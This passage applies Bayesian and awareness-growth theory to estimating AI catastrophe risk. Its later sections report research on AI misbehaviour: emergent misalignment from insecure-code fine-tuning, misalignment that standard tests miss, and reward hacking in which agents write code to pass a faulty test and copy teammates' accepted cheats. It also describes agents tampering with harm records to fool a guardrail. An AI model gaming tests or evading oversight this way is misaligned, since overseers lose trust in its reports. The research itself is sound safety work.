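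Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes a closely related version whose hypotheses are every probability distribution a computer can calculate. If the data come from one of these distributions, the reasoner's predictions will converge on the true probabilities with probability 1. With these hypotheses, the company whose two models allowed only failure rates of 1% and 10% would have learned the true rate of 3% and would also have noticed if failures came in clusters.

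Another guarantee, which holds for any data, limits how much worse the reasoner's predictions can be than those of any hypothesis she includes. Suppose the penalty for each prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so a 50% prediction has a penalty of 1. If a hypothesis has prior weight w, the reasoner's total penalty exceeds the hypothesis's by at most −log₂ w. This is because her probability for the data is a weighted sum over hypotheses, so it is at least w times the probability this hypothesis gives the data. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess is at most 100, however many predictions she makes.

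This seems to cover the drifting copies. If some program generates a history in which they cause a disaster, that history has a positive probability even though nobody has thought of it. But the program only prints bits, so someone must still specify which histories count as harm before a company can use the probability. The limit of 100 also restricts only how many bad predictions there are, not when they occur, so one of them could be about the catastrophe.

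### Computability, language and size

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no program can learn to predict every sequence that a program can generate. Sterkenburg gives a short proof. For any program that outputs probabilities for the next bit, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and choosing a bit to which it gave 50% or less. A computer can generate this sequence, but the program's predictions never converge on it.

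A predictor that succeeds on all such sequences must therefore be uncomputable, as Solomonoff's is. A computer can approximate its predictions, but there is no general way to tell how close an approximation is. Anyone who stops the approximation at some point and acts on the result is using a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies again.

The prior also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs the programs. A theory that is short in one language may be long in another. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists usually treat the choice as insignificant because any universal machine can emulate any other, so the probabilities they assign differ by at most a constant factor. That factor matters little with endless data, but it can determine the conclusion when data are as limited as they are for AI. *Embedded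 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) includes a lemma that for any eight strings, some universal machine gives them a combined prior probability of at least 99%. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any policy can be optimal under some choice of machine.

Even with a good language, a reasoner inside the world could not hold a full model of it, because the world includes her and other people and AI systems at least as complicated as she is. The laws of physics might fit into a short program, but using it to predict next year would take far more computation than any part of the world can perform.

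### Whether the ideal is a useful guide

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that Solomonoff induction is helpful even as an ideal that nobody reaches. His essay *Against strong bayesianism* compares it to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up every response in a huge table. Blockhead could act like a superintelligence for a million years without doing anything like reasoning, so studying it would teach us little about reasoning. Ngo thinks the same is true of a Solomonoff inductor, which simulates every possible universe.

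He imagines a conversation in which Alice tries to imitate an ideal Bayesian literally. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, so Alice asks whether she should worry about evil demons. An ideal Bayesian also gains nothing from making predictions before the evidence arrives, so she proposes to stop testing her theories that way. Bob, a Bayesian, rejects each suggestion as silly. Non-Bayesians also give the advice Bob has left, such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind when the evidence changes.

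One reader replied by comparing Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine that no real engine can outperform. Its equations don't improve a car by themselves, but a good engine designer knows them. The comparison is weaker because Solomonoff induction doesn't set a single standard, as Carnot's limit does for given temperatures. Sterkenburg points out that every computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some machine, so the ideal can't rank two real methods without an argument for a particular machine. He suspects that such arguments are really arguments for particular assumptions about the data.

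In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo objects that Bayesians give probabilities to claims that are either true or false, whereas scientists mostly work with models that are partly true. The Earth is not exactly a sphere, for example, but a spherical model is much closer to the truth than a flat one. Ngo regards Bayesianism as a special case, suited to problems where people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is completely true. In his view, most scientific work consists of constructing hypotheses. He writes that physicists would have solved quantum gravity long ago if every physicist with a doctorate had supplied one bit of usable evidence about it.

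A critic replied that a Bayesian can handle approximation without degrees of truth. If someone says a shop is 500 metres away, a Bayesian can assign probabilities to how many metres off the figure is. This works well for a distance because the possible errors are easy to list, but for a theory of how advanced AI will behave, listing them is most of the difficulty.

### Catastrophes without a precedent

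*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that even a reasoner who could run Solomonoff induction might have no well-founded p(doom). The essay calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks agree on it given the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact qualifies because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it. Rival theories of AI catastrophe, the essay argues, predict the same record up to now and differ only about what comes next. The likelihood ratio between them therefore stays near 1, and their posterior odds depend mostly on the prior.

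Suppose two analysts agree that one of two theories is right. A catastrophe has a 60% chance under the dangerous theory and a 2% chance under the reassuring one. The first analyst assigns the dangerous theory a probability of 80%, and the second assigns it 10%. A quiet year is 1.2 times as probable under the reassuring theory as under the dangerous one. The analysts could also look for a warning sign that has a 90% chance of appearing by a certain date under the dangerous theory and a 10% chance under the reassuring one. For simplicity, the evidence bears only on which theory is right, and each row below starts from the original priors.

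| Evidence | First analyst's p(doom) | Second analyst's p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 7.8% |
| A quiet year | 47% | 6.9% |
| One warning sign fails to appear | 20% | 2.7% |
| Two independent signs fail to appear | 4.7% | 2.1% |

After a quiet year without the warning signs, the analysts are almost where they started. They can conclude little more than that p(doom) lies between 2% and 60%. Econometricians call this partial identification, a term associated with Charles Manski. The data limit a quantity to a range, and choosing a point within that range requires a further assumption.

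The essay argues that averaging over many theories, as an ideal reasoner does, may not steady the result even when some of the theories are moderate, because a change of language can shift whole clusters of theories at once. Suppose one language makes the dangerous theories 5 bits shorter than the reassuring ones, and another makes them 5 bits longer. The prior odds in favor of the dangerous theories are then 32 to 1 in the first language and 1 to 32 in the second. With the same two risks, p(doom) is 58% in the first language and 3.8% in the second.

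New evidence may even move people's estimates further apart. In the essay's example, an AI system discovers a large number of unknown security flaws. Someone who expects AI to escape human control raises her estimate of the risk, because she sees the system's abilities outrunning the safeguards. Someone who expects institutions to adapt lowers hers, because she sees a warning that will bring regulation. This can certainly happen, but the essay assumes that much of the evidence about AI has this effect and does not measure how much.

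A commenter objected that aliens who had never seen a large impact could still use physics to work out what a moon-sized meteor would do to their planet. Theories of AI catastrophe, the commenter argued, likewise rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics that people can test every day. The essayist agreed about the meteor, because nobody disputes the mechanism, but replied that people do dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. A theory also has several parts, so two rivals can share the same successful account of today's algorithms and institutions and still predict different outcomes. Both then predict the same present, so everyday data cannot favour one outcome over the other.

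That answer is correct for theories that differ only in what they predict about the final outcome, but the actual rivals may not be like that. For example, a theory on which training tends to produce deceptive systems makes predictions that researchers can test now. The essay also goes too far in claiming that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. Such a record would have a probability of about one in 600 million under a theory that put the risk at 2% a year, so only theories that place the danger later would remain plausible.

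The essay proposes that rivals agree beforehand on an observable precursor, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on what its appearance would mean. It also raises a separate problem of definition, which is that no program can tell from a finite history whether humanity has permanently lost its potential, since a recovery might come later. A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing an event with a deadline, but she will then be estimating something narrower.

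### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel start from the fact that a reasoner is too small to model the whole world. Their theory, infra-Bayesianism, bases learning and choice on incomplete hypotheses, which can be true even when the reasoner has no complete hypothesis that is true.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects move, but can only give a range of possible behaviour for the people around it. A hypothesis therefore assigns each action a set of probability distributions over what the robot will observe. The actual distribution may change from day to day or depend on what the robot did before. A hypothesis is true if the actual distribution always lies in its set, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

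The agent values an action at its lowest expected reward in the set, as in maxmin. The highest of these values is the hypothesis's guaranteed reward. Appel and Kosoy measure learning by regret, which is the guaranteed reward over T rounds minus the reward the agent collects. For two kinds of problem, they prove that an algorithm can keep regret from growing faster than roughly the square root of T. If regret were exactly the square root, the agent would fall short by an average of 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. In the long run, the agent does about as well as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis on its list, without ever having a full model. The algorithm is too slow for practical use.

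Infra-Bayesianism also changes the update rule, to stop maxmin from abandoning its plans. Earlier, a company that knew 8% of its systems were faulty had reason to pay to avoid a free test, because either result would have made it withhold a system it was right to release. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain the repair. Each member of the set becomes a probability distribution with a scale factor λ and an added number b, and

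value = λ × expected reward + b

When an observation rules out some possibilities, the reward that the agent expected from them moves into b instead of disappearing.

Suppose the company planned to release the system whatever the test showed, and the tool then finds the pattern. Each result had a probability of one half, so each branch has a weight of one half. The table shows the values at the two ends of the company's range, before the final rescaling.

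| Share of faulty systems with the pattern | b, from the other result | Value of release | Value of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.92 | 4.12 − 2.92 = 1.2 | −2.92 |
| 90% | 4.12 | −2.92 + 4.12 = 1.2 | 4.12 |

The lowest value is 1.2 for release and −2.92 for withholding, so the company keeps to its plan and has no reason to avoid the test. But its choice now depends on what it would have gained after a result that did not occur. Elga would object to this, since he argued that a bet Sally had already rejected should make no difference to her next choice.

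Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent. When they gave it a single distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian. In their main test, the agent repeatedly chose between two options that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 70% and 30%. In risky worlds, the better option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000, about 1% per choice judging by the reported losses. The agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. Regret here is how much less expected reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in.

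| Actual worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The badly mistaken Bayesian reasoned correctly from her prior. She gave the risky world a 1% chance, and in that world the higher-paying option had a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Her expected loss from choosing it was therefore only 0.1 per choice, less than the extra 0.4 it paid. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided her mistake, but its regret of 39.6 in safe worlds means that it took the lower-paying option about 99 times.

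Both agents had the trap on their list from the beginning, so the experiment tests ambiguity about a known danger and provides little evidence about missing models. The program also handles only small sets of hypotheses and only decisions without lasting consequences. The guarantee requires at least one hypothesis to be true, even if it describes the world only partially. For example, the hypothesis that monitoring will catch at least 90% of faults offers no protection if monitoring catches none. A hypothesis that allows anything is certainly true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward. The agent must also be able to calculate its reward from what it observes, so the reward leaves out any harm that leaves no trace in its observations.

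### Scientist AI and the true theory

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a project that would put Bayesian reasoning inside a safety system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another answers questions with probabilities based on those theories. People could use it as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before an AI agent acts and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

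*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what such a guardrail could guarantee. Because the true theory may have a low posterior probability, the paper does not simply average the theories' estimates. One of its methods picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability. If a theory with a posterior of 90% puts the chance of harm at 1%, and a theory with a posterior of 10% puts it at 50%, the products are 0.009 and 0.05. The guardrail therefore uses 50%, whereas averaging would give 5.9%. If the observations are independent and come from one unchanging source, after enough of them the guardrail's figure will be at least as high as the true chance of harm.

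An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns does not produce such data. For that case they prove instead that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the true theory's prior is 1%, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.05%. A guardrail that uses the most pessimistic theory whose posterior is above a low enough cutoff will therefore probably never understate the risk.

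All these guarantees require the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior probability. The guarantee with the cutoff also requires the designers to know a minimum for that prior so that they can set the cutoff. Under a Solomonoff prior, a true theory 100 bits long would need a cutoff of about 4 × 10⁻³², low enough for a great many far-fetched theories to block an action.

If the true theory is missing, the posterior may never settle, as Berk showed in 1966 and the 2024 paper also shows. The estimate of harm could still be high enough by luck, if a false theory on the list is sufficiently pessimistic. But if every listed theory gives an action a 1% chance of harm, and the drifting copies make the true chance 30%, the guardrail will estimate 1% however much data it has.

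In their experiment, a simulated agent chose among ten actions, some of which could cause an explosion. The guardrail considered all 1,024 possible settings of the simulation, so the experiment did not test what happens when the truth is missing. Even with the truth included, a very low cutoff made the guardrail reject almost everything, and a high one allowed actions that often caused explosions. With cutoffs in between, it did about as well as simple averaging.

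According to the 2025 proposal, a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because training would bring it closer to the one correct solution of a mathematical problem. That solution still depends on a prior and on the theories that the system can express. Extra computing power would help with a missing theory only if the system could generate that theory.

Updating can also favor a false theory when the true one is on the list. The 2024 paper considers a system that learns about harm from records. If an AI agent tampers with the records, a theory that predicts the records will fit the data better than one that predicts the harm itself. The paper suggests counting the tampering as harm, so that the guardrail is designed to prevent the first instance. Designers can do that only if they think of tampering beforehand.

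## Failure modes nobody has thought of

Suppose one of the company's auditors thinks of the drifting copies while reading programs that its AI system has written. The auditors must now add a row to their list and decide how probable that possibility is. Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for thinking of a possibility one had not conceived of before.

The auditors can't use conditionalization to get a probability for the new row. To find the probability of drift given evidence E, they would divide P(drift and E) by P(E), but they had no value for P(drift and E). Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* separates the rule into two requirements. A person who learns E must become certain of E, and she must keep all her probabilities conditional on E unchanged. Both requirements apply only to propositions she could already assess. Entering drift in advance with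 a probability of zero would not have helped, since zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without further investigation or reflection. Early industrialists were unaware of a global greenhouse effect because nobody had the concepts to describe it. A person can also be unaware of a possibility because it has slipped her mind. Drawing on an episode in Australia in the 1920s, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who wants to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She asks whether the moth will eat the cactus but doesn't consider that it might become a pest itself. In the real episode the moth eradicated the cactus, but some of Australia's other introduced species turned out badly.

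### The catch-all hypothesis

The auditors could have prepared for surprises by keeping a row for "something else". The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all in 1970. Like any other hypothesis, it needs a prior and a likelihood, and the likelihood is harder to supply.

Suppose the auditors give the catch-all a prior of 5% and reduce the other two priors to 9.5% for an ordinary fault and 85.5% for a sound system. The test then raises an alarm. The auditors know it does so for 80% of faulty systems and 5% of sound ones, but they don't know how often it would do so if something they had never imagined were true.

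| Chance of an alarm under "something else" | Ordinary fault | Sound | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| 50% | 53% | 30% | 17% |
| 100% | 45% | 25% | 30% |

In every row, an ordinary fault is about 1.8 times as probable as a sound system. The auditors can therefore compare the hypotheses on their list without knowing anything about the catch-all, as the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn have pointed out. But to decide whether to release the system, the company also needs the total probability of harm, which depends on the last column.

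Shimony's solution was to give each investigation a "local" set of possibilities and calculate probabilities only within it. Wenmackers and Romeijn would give the catch-all an indefinite probability or none at all. Either way, the auditors could report a 64% chance of an ordinary fault only on the assumption that their list is complete.

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all. She thinks its critics confuse being unable to describe a possibility with knowing nothing about it. For example, a person who has heard only of novels and poetry collections may receive a wrapped book from a friend. If she knows that the friend loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think the book is neither. A physicist who knows how many past theories scientists have abandoned may likewise expect the true theory to be one that nobody has formulated.

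De Canson adds that hypotheses on the list can be just as difficult as the catch-all. Someone with no training in physics understands two named theories of fundamental physics no better than she understands "some other theory". This is a good answer to the claim that the catch-all is a uniquely bad hypothesis, but the auditors still lack the likelihood they need, because they learned how the test performs from systems with faults they could recognise.

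Steele and Stefánsson raise a different doubt, that to make sense of "everything else" a person would seem to need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those she cannot describe. De Canson replies that the probability axioms already require this of her, since anyone who gives a probability to "a novel or poems" must also give one to "neither". Steele and Stefánsson accept that people can think about such propositions, but doubt that rationality requires everyone to do so.

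### Refining and extending the four layers

Grossi shows how much these choices matter in Cappelen and colleagues' four-layer model of AI catastrophe, starting from the 6.25% risk that comes from 50% for every layer. Grossi notes that people will probably use AI to oversee AI. If alignment has failed, methods of oversight that depend on aligned AI will fail too. He therefore splits the 50% chance of successful oversight equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not. Only the second 25% remains once alignment has failed, so oversight fails 75% of the time:

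0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

This is an increase of half, though Grossi calls it roughly a third. He then adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on research into powerful AI, which is unavailable if the attempt at a ban has failed. Dividing the 50% equally among the three kinds leaves only one-sixth, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

A defender of the original figure can answer that its 50% for oversight was already conditional on the failure of alignment, so there was nothing to subtract. Grossi's assumptions also conflict. He supposes that aligned AI would certainly provide oversight, so that kind of oversight should be at least as probable as alignment, which means at least 50% rather than 25%. His calculation is still a fair warning to anyone who chose 50% out of ignorance, because dividing "oversight" into parts and treating them as equally likely gives a different answer.

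The catch-all for unknown survival stories has a larger effect. If Grossi gives it a 50% chance of failing, the risk halves to 3.1%. If it turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk is only 0.39%. He concludes that nobody can sensibly give the catch-all a number or even a range, and that the same is probably true of the risk of catastrophe.

Grossi considers only overlooked ways to survive, but there may also be overlooked routes to disaster. For example, many AI systems of ordinary ability might together cause a catastrophe that the model expects only from extremely powerful ones, so a technical plateau would give no protection. If such a route has probability q and is independent of the four layers, the total risk is

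1 − (1 − 0.0625) × (1 − q)

| Addition to the four-layer model | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25% |
| One unknown survival story | 3.1% |
| Four unknown survival stories | 0.39% |
| Unlisted route to disaster, q = 5% | 10.9% |
| Unlisted route to disaster, q = 20% | 25% |

The largest figure is 64 times the smallest, although the estimates for the four original layers are the same throughout. At q = 20%, the unlisted route accounts for most of the risk, and further study of the four layers could not bring the total below 20%.

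Grossi also worries that the unknown stories may interact with the known ones, and that trying to strengthen one layer can weaken another. He suggests that countries cut research into nuclear power after accidents such as Chornobyl and were left with older, less safe reactors. A failed attempt to ban AI research might similarly leave people with outdated methods of oversight.

A Bayesian can represent this effect once she has thought of it. Suppose a ban has a 20% chance of success, and the other three layers each have a 50% chance. If nobody tries for a ban, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. Trying for one lowers the risk to 10% if the attempt doesn't affect oversight. But if a failed attempt would reduce the chance of successful oversight from 50% to below 37.5%, trying for the ban makes a catastrophe more likely.

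### Keeping the old ratios

When a new possibility appears, a person who gave it no probability has to take some from the other possibilities. Suppose a program written by the company's system has leaked customer data, and the auditors have put the probability of a hidden fault at 60% and of misuse by a customer at 40%. Then someone suggests that the drifting copies caused the leak. If the auditors keep their old figures, they will pay €60 for a ticket that pays €100 if the cause was a hidden fault, and €40 for one that pays €100 if it was misuse. Together, the tickets cost €100. They return €100 if the cause was a hidden fault or misuse and nothing if it was drift, so the auditors can lose money but never gain any.

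In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for making room, which they called reverse Bayesianism. The ratios between the old probabilities stay the same. With P for the old probabilities and P⁺ for the new ones,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

If the auditors give drift 10%, the probability of a hidden fault falls to 54% and that of misuse to 36%, so a fault is still one and a half times as probable as misuse. If they later rule out drift, conditionalization restores the original 60% and 40%. Adding a possibility under this rule exactly reverses the effect of eliminating one. The rule doesn't determine the 10% figure, however.

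Wenmackers and Romeijn adopted the same idea for rival scientific theories, and the philosopher Richard Bradley adopted it for beliefs in general. The idea is appealing because learning of a third suspect is not, by itself, evidence about which of the first two is guilty. The same principle applies when an old possibility is divided into new ones. If the auditors realise that a hidden fault could come from the training data or from the training method, the probabilities they give these two cases should add up to the probability they gave a hidden fault before.

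### Counterexamples

Steele and Stefánsson argue that a new possibility sometimes does affect the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she has to work late, but he sees her enter his best friend's house and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. For illustration, he might begin with 90% for an affair and 10% for an innocent friendship. If he then gives the party 50% and divides the rest in the old ratio, he has 45% for an affair, 5% for friendship without a party and 50% for friendship with one. Friendship has risen from 10% to 55% and is now more probable than an affair.

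In another of their examples, a new distinction shifts old probabilities. A person knows her cinema is showing a foreign-language film, but not whether it is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, which she associates with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely to her.

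A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that she should have made this inference earlier, or that she first becomes aware of the distinction and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have made the inference earlier because she lacked the idea that connected the owner to the film. They also see no separate event from which she could have learned afterwards. They conclude that the old ratios should stay fixed only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison.

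Mahtani (2020) shows in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that even this restriction can give the wrong answer. In her first example, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. In her second example, someone is about to toss a fair coin that you believe has a lion on the tails side. Then you learn that some coins of that kind have Stonehenge there instead.

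| Example | Before | Reasonable probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord 50%, tenant (Bob) 50% | Landlord 33%, Bob 33%, other tenant 33% |
| Coin | Heads 50%, tails (lion) 50% | Heads 50%, lion 40%, Stonehenge 10% |

The possibility of another tenant makes it more probable that a tenant is singing, but the possibility of another picture doesn't make tails more probable. Because the two examples have the same logical form, no rule that depends only on the form and the old probabilities can get both right. In the coin example, the restricted rule would keep heads and the lion equally probable, and so make a fair coin more likely to land tails.

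The same ambiguity affects the drifting copies. Suppose the auditors had estimated a 10% probability that the system would cause a disaster. If they got this figure by adding up the probabilities of the causes they could think of, drift is a new cause and should raise the total. If they got it from how often similar systems had caused disasters for any reason, drift may explain some of the disasters they had already counted, and the total can stay at 10%. A new story about how AI could destroy humanity should therefore raise some people's p(doom) more than others', even if they started with the same number.

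Mahtani explains this by saying that people have attitudes towards possibilities that have never crossed their minds. Hearing that a third person lives in what looks like a shared flat would surprise you only mildly on your first visit, but it would astonish you if you had stayed there many times and nobody had ever mentioned a third person. You had not thought about another tenant in either case, but you were disposed to react differently. On this view, the starting probabilities in the table leave out part of what you believed. A company would still struggle to use such attitudes, because its auditors can't examine their attitude to drift until someone has mentioned it.

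### Whether any rule is binding

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, takes six arguments for conditionalization and finds that they have different implications for how a person should respond when she becomes aware of a new possibility. In two of them, she compares plans for responding to what she might learn and chooses the one with the best expected result. She cannot compare plans for a possibility she has not conceived, because considering it would already make her aware of it, so these two arguments allow any response. Two others require her present probabilities to be an average of those she might adopt later, which still allows almost any response.

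In the last two arguments, she uses her old probabilities to choose her new ones. Both arguments imply that she shouldn't change any of her old probabilities when she merely divides an old possibility into parts. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict. In his example, someone knows nothing about Jan's politics and assigns a probability of one third to each of three positions: liberal, centrist and conservative. They then discover that there are two kinds of liberal. They might reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, as they would have done if they had known about them from the start. That raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from one third to one half.

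Pettigrew concludes that old probabilities guide a person only while she still sees the world through them. They often lose this authority when she realises that she would have started with different ones if her list of possibilities had been longer. The loss usually affects only some of her probabilities, so someone who rethinks Jan's politics can keep her estimate of the number of white rhinos. But Pettigrew offers no norm for when the authority should lapse. Two auditors who start with identical probabilities could therefore hear about the drifting copies, learn nothing else, and rationally end up with very different ones.

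De Canson thinks orthodox Bayesianism needs no such departure, because a person with a catch-all treats every new idea as a finer division of a possibility she already had. When the person with the wrapped book hears about short stories, she splits "something else" into "short stories" and "something else again", just as she might split "poems" into verse and prose. The table compares how this approach and reverse Bayesianism handle the data leak.

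| Cause of the leak | No catch-all | After reverse Bayesianism | With a catch-all | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | 60% | 54% | 48% | 48% |
| Misuse | 40% | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Drifting copies | not listed | 10% | not listed | 10% |
| Something else | not listed | not listed | 20% | 10% |

Refinement doesn't change the probabilities of a fault or of misuse, and the auditors can then update on evidence about drift in the usual way. As the last column shows, they still leave some probability for surprises, whereas the reverse Bayesian has again assigned all of hers to named causes.

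However, the auditors had to choose 20% before they knew what the catch-all might contain, and 10% once they did. If drift seems 40% probable as soon as someone explains it, it won't fit within the catch-all's 20%. The auditors would have to take probability from the listed causes, and conditionalization allows that only if they have learned something. De Canson shows how to represent awareness growth without giving up the probability axioms, but leaves open which further norms, if any, should determine the new numbers.

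### Emergent misalignment

A discovery from early 2025 tests these ideas. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks to write code with security holes. laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA* reports that the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But it also gave harmful answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. It told one user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

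*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two kinds of control that were compared with these models. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the prompts gave a harmless educational reason for it. The security holes alone therefore don't explain the effect.

The researchers found the effect by chance, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes their summary that respondents found the real results "highly surprising", especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

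This survey comes close to measuring what Mahtani describes. Respondents who had never thought of the effect became aware of it by reading the list. Their surprise revealed an attitude they already had, and suggests that they would have given the effect a low probability if asked. But surprise doesn't show how many respondents had thought of the effect before, so the survey cannot distinguish people who were unaware of it from people who had considered it and thought it unlikely.

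The discovery also changed how some people compared older hypotheses. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recalls that some people in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought it might be very good news. They had feared that training on particular examples would produce only small islands of good behaviour. The finding that a few bad examples could make a model bad in general suggested that a few good ones might make it good in general. Someone who reasoned this way would have given higher odds that alignment training could work. This is not a clean counterexample to reverse Bayesianism, which applies when a person learns no new evidence, because the experiment supplied the idea and the evidence together.

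Researchers still disagree about whether emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly more broadly, is a new kind of failure. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, across a range of models trained on insecure code, those with better alignment at the start tended to deteriorate more. It interprets the effect as the erosion of earlier alignment training. If that is right, a person who already allowed for alignment training wearing off need not raise her total estimate of failure. If narrow training instead creates a bad character that was not a risk before, she may need to raise it.

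Adding this effect to the list of known failure modes didn't make the list complete. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes work at Imperial College London in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports produced the same effect as insecure code, and did so more often. The training material may not need to be harmful. *Position* (2026) reports on models trained on statements of either aesthetic preference or a taste for toilet humour and similar subjects. Researchers classed 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned in the first case and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) in the second. Earlier researchers had found about 4% after training on malicious code.

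*Conditional misalignment* (2026) also describes cases that the standard test misses. Researchers took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on helpful, harmless and honest answers. After 10,000 such examples, one GPT-4o model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. But when the researchers added instructions like those in the original coding data, it gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight. A company that had added emergent misalignment to its list of failure modes and tested for it in the usual way would have concluded that the problem was gone.

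A later experiment, described in Astral Codex Ten, found a narrower effect. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. It cheated freely when it expected a grade. Otherwise, like the ordinary version, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. People who expected one bad habit to spread everywhere had considered the right possibility but needed to add the condition under which it occurs.

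### Cheating that spreads between agents

A test can leave out a failure mode that its designers could have thought of. Developers have mostly tested AI agents one at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, put them in groups, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The agent could report the faulty test, submit honest code that failed it, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

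In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Someone who knew only the 7% figure for lone agents and assumed that agents behave independently would badly underestimate the risk in a team. Suppose three agents see a teammate's cheat accepted. The chance that all three cheat is about 0.03% if each has a 7% chance of cheating, but 83% if each has a 94% chance. The 7% figure was accurate for lone agents, but the state space behind it did not include what an agent had seen its teammates do.

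De Canson would represent this omission as a new distinction that cuts across the old possibilities, like the one between paperbacks and hardbacks. Bradley's version of reverse Bayesianism would then require the company to keep its old probability that an agent cheats and divide it between agents that have seen another agent cheat and agents that have not. That seems wrong if the company plans to use teams, because merely realising that agents will read one another's work is a good reason to expect more cheating than the tests of lone agents suggested, much as thinking about language made a thriller more likely.

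Listing the spread of cheating as one failure mode would still leave a lot unspecified. Vaid varied the conditions and found large differences:

- An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway.
- After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.
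- In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.
- On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the result may depend on the task.

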